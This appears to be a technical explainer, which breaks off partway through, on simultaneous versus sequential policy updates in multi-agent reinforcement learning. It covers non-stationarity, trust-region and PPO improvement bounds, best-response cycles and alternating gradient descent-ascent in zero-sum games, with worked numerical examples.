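# Simultaneous and Sequential Policy Updates in Multi-Agent Learning: Non-Stationarity, Improvement Guarantees and Safety Limits

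## What does it mean for agents to learn at the same time or in turn?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn in a shared environment. Its applications include warehouse logistics, traffic management and teams of robots. Each agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward later. When one agent changes its behaviour, it also changes the situation the others are learning about. The designer therefore has to decide when each agent changes its behaviour, a question that doesn't arise with a single learner.

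In a simultaneous update, all agents compute their new policies from the policies in place before the update, without seeing one another's changes. In a sequential update, agents change one at a time, and each accounts for the changes already made. The choice affects whether learning converges, whether performance can fall from one round of training to the next, and whether safety limits hold while the agents are still learning.

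### Games, policies and returns

The usual mathematical model is the Markov game, or stochastic game. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a rule giving the probability of each next state, a reward function for each agent, and a discount factor γ that is at least 0 and less than 1. At each time step, all agents choose their actions simultaneously. Their combined actions, called the joint action, determine the rewards and the probability of each next state.

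An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, in the form of probabilities over actions in each state. All the agents' policies together make up the joint policy π. Agent *i*'s return is the discounted sum of future rewards that it can expect:

$$J^i(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r^i(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here $s_t$ is the state and $a_t$ is the joint action at time *t*. Each agent's return depends on the whole joint policy, and this dependence causes most of the difficulties in the subject.

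*The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) studies a repeated "climbing game" with two agents and a single state. In each round, agent A picks a column of a payoff table, agent B picks a row, and both receive the number in the chosen cell.

| | A plays a0 | A plays a1 | A plays a2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B plays b0 | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| B plays b1 | −30 | 7 | 6 |
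| B plays b2 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Suppose both agents start by choosing each action with equal probability. The average payoff over the nine cells is about −3.4. Action a2 earns A about 3.7 on average, so its advantage, meaning how much better it is than the current policy's average in that state, is about +7.1. Action a0 earns about −6.3 on average and has an advantage of about −2.9, although only a0 can lead to the payoff of 11. An agent that learns from advantages will therefore come to choose a2 more often.

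A Nash equilibrium is a joint policy from which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone. The climbing game has two deterministic equilibria, (a0, b0) with a reward of 11 and (a1, b1) with a reward of 7. The pair (a2, b2) gives a reward of 5 and is not an equilibrium, because B can switch to b1 and get 6.

Both agents here have a shared goal because they receive the same reward. In rock-paper-scissors the goals are opposed, because one player's gain is the other's loss. Many situations are mixed. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. These cases need different standards of success. A team with a shared goal has a single return, so its learning can be judged by whether that return ever falls. Two opponents' returns can't both rise, so a more natural test for them is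 whether play approaches an equilibrium.

### A target that moves

Now suppose A stays fixed at a2 and only B learns. B starts at b2, where both agents get 5, discovers that b1 gives it a higher return, and switches. A's return rises from 5 to 6 even though A has not changed its action. A's best action also changes, from a2 to a1, which gives A 7 against b1. Whatever A learned about its actions while B played b2 is now out of date.

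This is non-stationarity, a change in one agent's effective environment caused by the other agents changing their policies. The payoff table stayed the same throughout. In *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Saberi Khomami and Vassileva (2026) stress that a teammate's new policy can likewise alter the dynamics an agent faces in an otherwise unchanged environment.

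Non-stationarity violates an assumption of the standard convergence proofs. Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's long-term value, provably finds the right values for a single agent that keeps trying every action. The proof assumes that transition probabilities and reward distributions do not change. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) explains that if the other agents follow fixed policies, even randomised ones, they are just part of the environment and single-agent methods suffice. The proof fails once the others learn, because the agent's best policy then changes with theirs. The agent cannot average these changes away as random noise because, as the survey *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out, they come from the structured learning of the other agents.

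Learning can still succeed without the proof. Claus and Boutilier showed that Q-learners with a shared goal reach an equilibrium in repeated games of this kind, provided their exploration decays suitably. In the climbing game, their agents first settled on (a2, b2), then B moved to b1 and A followed to a1. They stayed there, with a payoff of 7 when 11 was available.

### From independent learners to the surveys

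*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tan, 1993) compared agents that learn independently with agents that share information. In one task, two hunters chased prey on a grid, and both were needed to make a catch. Each independent hunter learned to head straight for a prey, which worked only when both happened to chase the same one, and their performance kept fluctuating during training. Tan attributed this to the hunters ignoring each other. Hunters that could also sense their partner learned more slowly at first, because they had more situations to tell apart, but later outperformed the independent ones. However, the experiment doesn't separate the effect of not knowing how a partner's policy is changing from the effect of not seeing where the partner is, since the independent hunters lacked both kinds of information.

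Claus and Boutilier partly separated the two. Their independent learners kept a value for each of their own actions. Their joint-action learners observed the partner's moves, kept a value for every combination of actions, and tracked how often the partner had played each action. In a simple coordination game, the joint-action learners did only slightly better. This is because a joint-action learner chooses its own action by averaging its values over what it believes the partner will do, which gives nearly the same values that an independent learner learns directly. Beliefs based on long experience also change slowly, so after B had moved to b1, A needed a great many observations before it followed.

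Hernandez-Leal and colleagues (2017) sorted a large literature by how an agent copes with other agents whose behaviour keeps changing. It may ignore the others, forget old experience, prepare for particular types of opponent, learn a model of the opponent, or reason about an opponent that is itself reasoning. Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues (2019) did the same for methods based on neural networks in *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They illustrate the problem with rock-paper-scissors, where one agent comes to favour paper, the other learns to play scissors, the first adapts to that, and the cycle can continue without end. Changing the order of updates differs from most of these methods because it can leave each agent's learning rule alone and change only when the rule runs.

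### Three ways to schedule the updates

Modern algorithms learn in batches. The agents run their current joint policy for a while to collect a batch of experience, called a rollout, and then compute new policies from it. A round is the period in which every agent updates once. *Order Matters* (Wang, Tian et al., 2023) distinguishes three schemes by how many rollouts a round contains and whether the agents take turns updating.

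| Scheme | Data in a round with *n* agents | What an agent can know of the others' changes |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh rollout after each agent's update | *n* rollouts, each used for one agent's update | The new data already reflect all earlier changes |
| One rollout, sequential updates | One rollout, which every agent reuses | Earlier agents' new policies are available, but the data predate them |
| One rollout, simultaneous updates | One rollout, which every agent uses | Nothing about the current round |

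In the first scheme, one agent learns while the others keep their policies fixed, so it faces an ordinary single-agent problem and the single-agent guarantees apply. Agent-by-agent policy iteration works this way. The drawback is that each update has less data. With ten agents and a budget of 10,000 time steps per round, each update learns from 1,000 steps, while in the other two schemes it learns from all 10,000. Sequential updates on one rollout are a compromise that keeps all the data, but the third agent in line has to judge its options against two partners whose new behaviour doesn't appear in that data. It can correct for this by reweighting the old experience, or ignore the difference and accept some error.

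In the climbing game, the agents again start at (a2, b2), and each updates by switching to its best reply. If B updates first, it moves to b1, A responds by moving to a1, and the round ends with a payoff of 7. If they update simultaneously, A is still responding to b2 and stays at a2, so the round ends at (a2, b1) with a payoff of 6, and A moves to a1 only in the next round. Taking turns doesn't always help, though. If A updates first, it has no reason to move, B then moves to b1, and the round also ends with a payoff of 6.

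The order in which agents update is separate from the order in which they act. In the setting of Wang and colleagues, agents act simultaneously at every time step, even when they update in turn. *GRASP* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) draws the distinction using two existing algorithms. Agents take turns updating in HAPPO, whereas in ACE they take turns acting, so that later agents know what earlier ones have done within the same time step. Two chess programs act in turn, but both could update at the same moment after every hundred games.

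### What a critic that sees everyone can do

A popular response to non-stationarity is to keep the updates simultaneous and give the training process more information. Many algorithms have an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which estimates how good actions are and is used only during training. The critic can therefore use information that no single agent will have when it acts. A centralised critic uses the observations and actions of all agents. Papoudakis and colleagues list it among the main remedies because, they argue, agents trained this way face no unexpected changes in the environment's dynamics.

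A centralised critic does make value estimates steadier. In the climbing game, a critic that looks only at A's action must give a2 a single value, but the correct value is 0, 6 or 5 depending on what B plays. A centralised critic stores all nine entries of the payoff table, which stay the same when B's policy changes. In games with several steps, its estimates are only partly steady, because the value of a joint action includes the results of later actions, which still depend on the agents' current policies.

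But A chooses a column, while the critic values individual cells, so A's update has to average over B's choices, and the choices in the rollout come from B's old policy. Lyu, Xiao and colleagues (2021) proved in *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that once the critics have converged, centralised and individual critics push the policies in exactly the same direction on average. They also used the climbing game, where the earlier result about joint-action learners recurred with neural networks. The centralised critic quickly learns that (a0, b0) is worth 11. But while B still plays at random, the samples for a0 are 11, −30 and 0 in equal parts, which average −6.3, so A moves away from a0 just as it would with its own critic.

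Lyu and colleagues themselves call the assumption of converged critics unrealistic. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a trade-off that appears when critics lag behind the policies. A centralised critic should be less affected by outdated values, but it makes the policy updates noisier, increasingly so as the number of agents grows. In the experiments of Lyu and colleagues, individual critics often performed better. Both kinds of critic evaluate the policies that the agents already have. Neither contains information about the policy B will adopt in the current update, which is why Zhou and colleagues call the actors "blind" at that moment.

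### Keeping each step small

When agents cannot see each other's next policy update, they can still limit how much each policy changes. The methods for this come from single-agent learning, where they address the related problem of estimating a new policy's return using only data from the old one. The new return exactly equals the old return plus the discounted sum of the old policy's advantages along the states that the *new* policy visits. Those states are not in the data, so the surrogate objective, L, uses the states that the old policy visited instead. L is therefore accurate only while the two policies remain close.

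Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, put a bound on the error:

$$J(\pi_{\text{new}}) \;\ge\; L(\pi_{\text{new}}) - \frac{4\gamma A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha^2$$

Here $A_{\max}$ is the size of the largest advantage, positive or negative, and α is the most probability that the update shifts between actions in any state. Because the penalty depends on the square of α, halving a small step roughly halves the gain in L but cuts the penalty to a quarter, so a small enough step secures an improvement if one is possible. The right-hand side equals the current return when the policy does not change. An agent that knows the advantages exactly and always picks the policy that maximises the right-hand side can therefore never do worse than before, a property known as monotonic improvement.

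The bound can guarantee an improvement only for very small policy changes. With γ = 0.99, the gain in L is at most $200\,\alpha A_{\max}$ and the penalty is $39{,}600\,\alpha^2 A_{\max}$, so α must be below about 0.005, or half a percentage point of probability. Schulman and colleagues acknowledged that the theoretical steps would be very small, and their practical algorithm, TRPO, replaces the penalty with a trust region, which caps the average distance between the old and new policies. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026), a paper on training language models, still starts from the bound.

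Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, is a cheaper stand-in, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced. It works with the probability ratio *r*, the new policy's probability of an action divided by the old policy's, and maximises the average over the data of

$$\min\big(r\hat{A},\ \text{clip}(r,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}\big)$$

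where $\hat{A}$ is the estimated advantage and ε is typically 0.2. Take an action that had probability 0.30. If it turned out well, the objective rewards making it more likely up to 0.36 and offers nothing beyond that. If it turned out badly, the reward for making it rarer stops at 0.24. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best run gets 1, clipping averaged 0.82 and the best penalty-based variant 0.74. With no limit at all the average was −0.39, which a disaster on one task dragged below zero.

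Clipping only removes the incentive to move the probability ratio outside a set range. The 2026 textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* warns that it does not constrain the ratio itself or the distance between policies, and does not guarantee safety. Updates driven by other samples can still push a ratio out of the range. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) also states that clipping does not define a formal trust region, but notes that a broader theory called mirror learning gives it improvement guarantees of a different kind.

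This all applies to one learner in a fixed environment. *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) addresses the extension to teams. The single-agent penalty covers only one source of error, the shift in visited states caused by the agent's own policy change. A single play of the climbing game has no later states, so if A learns while B stays fixed, the penalty is zero and the surrogate is exact for a step of any size. If B also learns, the surrogate is no longer exact. A's estimate that a2 is worth 5 was correct for the rollout, but it becomes wrong as soon as B switches to b1.

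## How can every agent improve its own policy while the team does worse?

In the climbing game, A's outdated estimate only delayed the team by a round. But when several agents act on outdated estimates at once, changes that would each help on their own can together make the team do worse. *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* gives an example small enough to work through by hand.

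### A game with two numbers

Two agents each draw a number, and both receive the product of the two numbers as their reward. Each agent's policy is a normal distribution with a variance of 1, and learning changes only its mean, μ. The agents draw independently and play once, so the return is the product of the means:

$$J = \mu_1\mu_2$$

The team does well when both means are far from zero and have the same sign. Suppose they start with opposite signs, at μ₁ = −0.25 and μ₂ = 0.25.

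A trust region limits the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between each agent's old and new policies to 0.5. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. For two normal distributions with a variance of 1, it equals half the squared distance between their means, so each agent can move its mean by at most 1 per update.

Agent 2's actions average 0.25, so agent 1 can increase the return by raising its own mean, and it moves to 0.75, the highest value allowed. Agent 1's actions average −0.25, so agent 2 can increase the return by lowering its own mean, and it moves to −0.75.

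| Who moves | μ₁ | μ₂ | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (start) | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.0625 |
| Agent 1 alone | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.1875 |
| Agent 2 alone | −0.25 | −0.75 | 0.1875 |
| Both simultaneously | 0.75 | −0.75 | −0.5625 |
| Agent 1, then agent 2 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.9375 |

Either agent's update alone turns the negative return positive. When both agents update simultaneously, their means end up on opposite sides of zero again, three times as far from it as before, and the return falls to −0.5625. If they take turns and agent 1 goes first, agent 2 computes its update after agent 1's mean has reached 0.75. Because that mean is now positive, agent 2 raises its own mean instead of lowering it, and the return rises to 0.9375. Starting with agent 2 gives the same return, but with both means negative.

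In the next round, simultaneous updates of the same size move the agents from 0.75 and −0.75 back to where they started, so the return alternates between −0.0625 and −0.5625 indefinitely.

Neither agent miscalculated. Each surrogate objective was exact as long as the partner's policy stayed fixed, and each agent kept within its trust region. Even a perfect centralised critic would not have given either agent its partner's next mean.

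### The product of the changes

Let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be the changes in the two means. Multiplying out the new return, $(\mu_1+d_1)(\mu_2+d_2)$, and subtracting the old one gives

$$\Delta J = \mu_2 d_1 + \mu_1 d_2 + d_1 d_2$$

The term $\mu_2 d_1$ is what the team would gain if only agent 1 moved, and $\mu_1 d_2$ is the same for agent 2. The cross term $d_1 d_2$ appears only when both agents move. In the simultaneous update, $d_1$ is 1 and $d_2$ is −1, so the cross term is −1. The individual gains are 0.25 each, which makes the total change −0.5.

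Simultaneous updates ignore the cross term because each agent maximises only its own gain. An agent that updates second already knows agent 1's change, $d_1$, so it can account for the cross term. Agent 2 then chooses a change of +1, which would have lowered the team's return by 0.25 under agent 1's old policy but now also adds 1 through the cross term.

The cross term can also help. If both means had started at 0.25, both agents would have moved up by 1, and the cross term would have added 1 to the sum of their individual gains, which were 0.25 each.

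Any game that two agents play once has the same structure, because the return depends on products of the two agents' action probabilities. When both agents update simultaneously, the return therefore changes by the sum of their individual gains plus a term containing products of their changes. A team of ten has 45 of these pairwise terms, as well as products of three or more agents' changes. In games with several steps, the changes also interact through the states the agents reach.

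Researchers in optimisation met the same problem when they tried to adjust many parameters of a model in parallel. *Parallel Coordinate Descent for L1-Regularized Loss Minimization* (Bradley, Kyrola and colleagues, 2011) studies models in which several weights change at once to reduce a single measure of error. It splits the effect of a parallel update into the progress that the changes would make separately and an "interference" term, which consists of products of pairs of changes. Interference is zero when the input variables are uncorrelated and grows as they become more correlated.

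Bradley and colleagues used this to predict how many weights to update at once. They predicted about 2 for an image dataset with 4,096 weights and about 158 for another with 1,024. In simulations, parallel updating gave almost the full speed-up up to these limits, and the method diverged soon after them. The formula assumes an error measure with a simple bowl shape, which a team's return rarely has, so the limits don't carry over to teams. But the comparison suggests that the number of agents matters less than how strongly their choices interact.

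Teams accept the interference that simultaneous updates cause because updating this way is faster. *Stability of Sequential and Parallel Coordinate Ascent Variational Inference* (2026) describes the same trade-off in a method for fitting statistical models, where parallel updates don't use changes made in the current round but are often easier to spread across many processors.

### How far the agents move

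In the two-number game, the size of the step decides whether the simultaneous update helps or hurts. Suppose each agent changes its mean by η times the slope of the return, as in ordinary gradient learning. Agent 1's slope is μ₂, or 0.25, and agent 2's is μ₁, or −0.25. The changes are then 0.25η and −0.25η, and the return changes by

$$\Delta J = 0.125\,\eta - 0.0625\,\eta^2$$

The individual gains grow in proportion to η, while the cross term grows with η². A simultaneous update therefore raises the return when η is below 2, with the largest gain at η = 1, and lowers it when η is above 2. The full trust-region step corresponds to η = 4, where the formula gives the same loss of 0.5 as before. With a KL limit below 0.125 instead of 0.5, the first simultaneous update would have raised the return.

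*Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* says that the return decreases in the joint update direction. Strictly speaking, the return rises at first and drops below its starting value only once each mean has moved by more than 0.5. Zhong, Kuba and colleagues (2023) return to the example in *Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* and add the missing condition that the learning rate is large.

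Small enough gradient steps increase a smooth shared return wherever its gradient is not zero. How small they must be depends on how strongly the agents interact, which the agents usually don't know. Smaller steps also slow learning. Bradley and colleagues could ensure that their parallel method converged by dividing each step by the number of simultaneous updates, but they found this too slow to be practical.

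Small steps don't guarantee a good outcome either. With η = 0.5, both means in the two-number game halve every round, and the return rises from −0.0625 towards 0. When both means are zero, neither agent can change the return alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium, even though the possible return has no upper limit. The means approach zero only because they start exactly opposite. In real training, random noise would break the symmetry and eventually push both means to the same side of zero.

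### Missing each other for ever

Under some learning rules, an agent switches outright from one action to another instead of taking small steps. Suppose two agents each choose left or right, and both get 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. A starts on the left and B on the right, so each agent's best reply is to switch to its partner's side. If both update simultaneously, they swap sides every round and never match. Either switch alone would raise the payoff by 1, but when both agents switch, the cross term of −2 cancels both gains. If A updates first, it moves to the right, B has no reason to move, and they match within one round.

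Berger (2007), in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play*, uses this kind of mismatch to explain why a convergence proof for turn-taking fails when players move simultaneously. In fictitious play, each player chooses the best reply to the average of its opponent's past actions. When a player changes its action, the new action does better than the old one against the opponent's last action. If the opponent keeps the same action, the change is a real improvement, and a series of real improvements towards a common goal can't lead back to its starting point. If both players change at once, the new pair of actions may be no better than the old pair. George Brown originally had the players take turns, but later researchers mostly adopted the simultaneous version, which treats the players symmetrically.

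Simultaneous best replies can also make a reasonably good team worse. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, two agents choose between actions 0 and 1. Both get 2 if their actions differ, 0 if both choose 0, and −1 if both choose 1. Suppose each agent chooses action 0 with probability 0.7, which gives an average return of 0.75. Against this partner, action 1 gives 1.1 on average and action 0 gives 0.6, so both agents switch to action 1 and get −1, the worst possible result. If they keep updating simultaneously, they alternate between both choosing 0 and both choosing 1, and never get 2. If they took turns instead, the first agent would switch to action 1, the second would then settle on action 0, and both would get 2.

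### How often simultaneous updates fail

Any one of these examples rules out a general guarantee of improvement for large simultaneous steps. The agents share a goal and know the exact value of every action, and in the two-number game they also limit the size of each update. The examples don't show how common such failures are, because they were chosen for their bad outcomes.

Ashkenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and Plumb (2025), in *Simultaneous Best-Response Dynamics in Random Potential Games*, analysed games in which each combination of actions has a random payoff that all players want to maximise. In every round, all players switch to their best reply to the previous round. With two players and enough actions, the process almost always ends in a two-step cycle like the one between left and right. Their bound implies that it reaches this cycle within about ten rounds with a probability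 of at least 95%.

The proof shows where the cycle comes from. A's action in round 1 is a reply to B's action in round 0, and B's action in round 2 is a reply to A's in round 1. These replies form a chain in which the players effectively take turns, and the chain climbs to an equilibrium. B's action in round 1 belongs to a second chain, which climbs separately and usually reaches a different equilibrium. In each round, one player's action comes from the first chain and the other's comes from the second, so when the chains reach different equilibria, the players' actions are mismatched.

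With three players, each player's reply depends on the actions of two others, and the chains no longer separate. In simulations with 50 actions per player, groups of three and four usually reached an equilibrium quickly, although Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues have no proof that this holds in general. With three players, simultaneous best replies converged roughly a thousand times faster than a gradient method that changes policies gradually, with only slightly lower final payoffs.

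Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues point out that a small random disturbance to each reply would break even the two-player cycle. In the left-right game, if each agent independently skipped its update half the time, exactly one would move in half of the rounds, so they would match after two rounds on average.

Larger groups can still fail in specially constructed cases. *Resource Allocation Game on Social Networks* (2018) describes a network in which all the players' simultaneous replies return them to the same mismatched proposals every two steps, although replies made one at a time always converge. In *Dynamics at the Boundary of Game Theory and Distributed Computing*, Jaggard, Schapira and colleagues (2015) proved a more general result for agents that follow fixed rules and respond only to the recent actions of others. If such a system has more than one resting point, some combination of starting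 point and update schedule will keep it from ever settling, even if every agent keeps getting its turn. In a team whose best replies are always unique, each switch by a single agent raises the shared payoff, so such a schedule must repeatedly update several agents at once.

Simultaneous updating remains common in practice, for example in MAPPO, a widely used multi-agent version of PPO. *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* aims its example at the MAPPO variant in which each agent has its own network. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration* (2026) assumes MAPPO-style updates and relies on mechanisms such as clipping to let agents "safely and collectively step toward a unified new joint policy". That may work well when the steps are small and the agents' choices interact weakly. In the two-number game, however,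 the return fell even though both agents stayed within their individual limits, so limiting each policy separately isn't enough to make the joint step safe.

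## Does taking turns stabilise agents with opposed goals?

In the two-number game, where the agents shared a goal, small enough steps kept their return from falling. Small steps give less protection when goals are opposed. In the simplest game between two opponents, agents that update simultaneously move away from the equilibrium whatever the step size.

A two-player zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, needs only a single function *f*(*x*, *y*). One player picks *x* to make *f* small and the other picks *y* to make it large. In gradient descent-ascent, *x* repeatedly takes a step down the slope of *f* and *y* takes a step up it, with a step size of η. The simultaneous form computes both slopes at the old point:

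$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}(x_t, y_t), \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + \eta\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial y}(x_t, y_t)$$

The alternating form differs in one place. The second player computes its slope at $(x_{t+1}, y_t)$, after the first player has moved.

### Spirals and loops

Take *f* = *xy*, the same product as in the two-number game, except that one player now wants it small. The only equilibrium is *x* = *y* = 0, because anywhere else at least one player has a slope to follow. A simultaneous update gives $x' = x - \eta y$ and $y' = y + \eta x$. When these are squared and added, the terms containing *xy* cancel:

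$$x'^2 + y'^2 = (1+\eta^2)(x^2+y^2)$$

Each round therefore multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by 1 + η². With η = 0.1, the squared distance grows about 2.7-fold in 100 rounds. The joint step is always at a right angle to the line from the equilibrium to the current point, so it ends further out. The agents spiral outward for any positive η, though more slowly when η is smaller.

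Under alternating updates, $y' = y + \eta x'$, and a different quantity stays exactly constant:

$$x^2 - \eta xy + y^2 \;=\; x x' + y^2 \;=\; x'^2 + \eta x'y + y^2 \;=\; x'^2 + y y' \;=\; x'^2 - \eta x'y' + y'^2$$

When the agents take turns, updating $x' = x - \eta y$ and then $y' = y + \eta x'$, the quantity $x^2 + y^2 - \eta xy$ stays constant. If the step size η is below 2, this keeps play on an ellipse around the equilibrium, so it neither converges nor diverges. With η = 0.1, the ellipse is almost a circle, about 5% longer than it is wide. When η is 2 or more, the curves are no longer closed and play can run off to infinity.

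A large step size of η = 1 makes the difference visible within six rounds:

| Round | Simultaneous (*x*, *y*) | Alternating (*x*, *y*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 1 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| 2 | (0, 2) | (0, 1) |
| 3 | (−2, 2) | (−1, 0) |
| 4 | (−4, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| 5 | (−4, −4) | (0, −1) |
| 6 | (0, −8) | (1, 0) |

*A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (Gidel, Berard and colleagues, 2018) proves that simultaneous play diverges and alternating play stays bounded in this game, and extends the result to versions with many variables.

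The game has the same structure as matching pennies, in which two players each choose left or right. One player, the matcher, wins 1 from the other if their choices match and loses 1 if they don't. Let *a* and *b* be the amounts by which the two players' probabilities of choosing left exceed one half. The matcher's expected payoff is then 4*ab*, so alternating learners circle around the equilibrium, where both players choose left or right with equal probability, as long as the probabilities stay between 0 and 1.

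### The final policy and the average policy

Whether alternating play converges depends on whether one looks at the players' current policies or at their policies averaged over all rounds so far. Convergence is usually measured by the duality gap, the total that the two players could gain if each switched to its best response while the other's policy stayed fixed. The gap is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium. Last-iterate convergence means that the gap of the current policies goes to zero, and average-iterate convergence means that the gap of the averaged policies does.

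In the table, the alternating players never settle, yet their six positions average exactly (0, 0). The reason is simple bookkeeping. Each round changes *x* by −η times the current *y*, so the total change in *x* over *T* rounds is −η times the sum of all the *y* values. Rearranged, this gives

$$\text{average of } y = \frac{x_0 - x_T}{\eta T}$$

and a similar formula holds for *x*. Alternating play keeps the numerator bounded, so the average shrinks in proportion to 1/*T*. Under simultaneous play with a fixed step size, the numerator grows exponentially and the average diverges as well.

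In *AltGDA Achieves Global O(1/T) Ergodic Convergence in Matrix Games*, Nan, Kroer and colleagues (2026) calculated how much the gap of the average policies can differ from that of the current policies in matching pennies. One player starts by choosing left three quarters of the time and the other starts by choosing it half the time. With η = 0.5, the average policies have a gap of at most 0.0025 after 1,000 rounds. The gap of the current policies starts at 0.5 and never falls below that value.

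This is no obstacle to solving a small game, because the solver can output the averaged probabilities. But a neural network deployed with its final weights plays the last iterate. In matching pennies, that policy favours whichever side it happened to favour when training stopped, and an opponent who notices can exploit it. Averaging the weights of many saved networks doesn't generally help, since the resulting network may not play the average policy. Choosing one saved network at random before each match reproduces the average, but it requires keeping many copies, and in a long match an opponent may work out which copy it faces.

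### How fast the average gets there

The formula for the average also explains the standard convergence rates. A simultaneous learner can limit the spiral over a run of *T* rounds by setting η = 1/√*T*. The squared distance then grows by a factor of $(1+1/T)^T$, which is always below 2.72, so the numerator stays bounded and the average shrinks like 1/√*T*. An alternating learner can keep η fixed, and its average shrinks like 1/*T*. Cutting the error to a tenth therefore takes 100 times as many rounds with simultaneous updates and 10 times as many with alternating updates.

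The proof is harder for real policies because probabilities cannot be negative. If a step would produce invalid probabilities, the algorithm moves to the nearest valid ones, and these corrections break the conservation law. Nan, Iyengar and colleagues (2025), in *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games*, overcame this problem for games with an interior equilibrium, one that gives every action a positive probability. Rock-paper-scissors has one, at one third each. In their simulation of that game, the path of play first hit the edge of the valid region several times, and each hit lowered an energy function, a generalisation of $x^2 - \eta xy + y^2$. The path then settled into a loop that no longer touched the edge, the energy stayed constant, and the gap of the average began to fall like 1/*T*.

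The theorem requires the step size η to be no larger than the smallest equilibrium probability divided by a measure of the payoffs' size. For rock-paper-scissors with payoffs of 1 and −1, that allows a step size of about 0.19, and the bound puts the gap below 0.01 after about 5,400 rounds. In million-round experiments on random games with up to 60 actions for one player and 120 for the other, alternating play at a fixed step size of 0.01 followed the 1/*T* rate, while simultaneous play at the same step size failed to converge.

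If the equilibrium gives some actions zero probability, the energy can rise as well as fall, and the 2025 proof covers only play that starts close to the equilibrium. The 2026 paper by Nan and colleagues removed this restriction by showing that the disturbances from hitting the edge have a bounded sum. The 1/*T* rate now holds for every game with finitely many actions, every starting point and every number of rounds, and the proof has been computer-checked in Lean.

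The guarantee can still be weak in practice. The gap is at most 7.5/(η*T*), and the largest permitted η is proportional to a number δ that measures how clear-cut the equilibrium is. δ is small if the equilibrium uses some action only rarely, or if an unused action is almost as good as the used ones. If δ is 0.01 and the payoff matrix has a norm of 1, η can be at most 0.0035, and the bound guarantees a gap of at most 0.01 only after about 212,000 rounds. Players who don't yet know the equilibrium also don't know δ, but for games with an interior equilibrium, the 2025 paper gives a rule that adapts the step size without this knowledge.

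### When each player has a pull of its own

In the game *xy*, nothing draws a player back towards zero except the opponent's reaction. Many games contain such a pull, for instance a penalty on extreme policies. A simple version is

$$f(x,y) = \tfrac{\mu}{2}x^2 + Lxy - \tfrac{\mu}{2}y^2$$

where μ is the strength of each player's own pull and *L* is the strength of the interaction. A simultaneous round now multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by

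$$(1-\eta\mu)^2 + \eta^2L^2$$

The first part pulls play inwards and the second is the outward spiral from before. The players can converge, but only if their steps are small enough for the inward pull to outweigh the spiral. When the ratio κ = *L*/μ is large, the best choice of η multiplies the squared distance by about 1 − 1/κ² each round. With κ = 100, the squared distance takes about 10,000 rounds to fall by 63%.

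Under alternating play, the players' own pull does not have to overcome an outward spiral. Apart from a wobble as play circles the equilibrium, the distance to it shrinks by a factor of 1 − ημ per round regardless of *L*, as long as η is at most 1/(2*L*). At that step size and κ = 100, the same reduction takes about 100 rounds. In *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) extended this comparison to smooth games where both players have a pull of their own. They proved that, once play is near the equilibrium, alternating play needs a number of rounds proportional to κ, while simultaneous play needs one proportional to κ². For a narrower class of games, a computer search for proofs gave the same rate from any starting point.

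Feng, Fujii and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous-Time Analysis of Heavy Ball Momentum in Min-Max Games*, studied learners with momentum, which add a fraction of their previous step to the next one. They generated three random games with 1,000 variables in which the interaction between the players was much stronger than the effect of each player's own variables. Alternating updates converged faster in all three games, and simultaneous updates diverged in two of them at the same settings.

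They also constructed a game in which simultaneous play reaches the equilibrium sooner than taking turns. In this game, one player has a very strong pull of its own and the other has almost none. The advantage of taking turns therefore depends on the interaction between the players being the main source of difficulty, which is common between opponents but not guaranteed in a zero-sum game.

### Anticipating the opponent's move

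Taking turns stops the spiral in *xy* without bringing play to the centre. Two older methods do bring it there, and both keep the updates simultaneous. In the extragradient method, the players first work out where an ordinary simultaneous step would take them. They then compute their slopes at that trial point, go back to where they started and take the real step using the new slopes. In *xy*, this gives

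$$x' = (1-\eta^2)\,x - \eta y, \qquad y' = (1-\eta^2)\,y + \eta x$$

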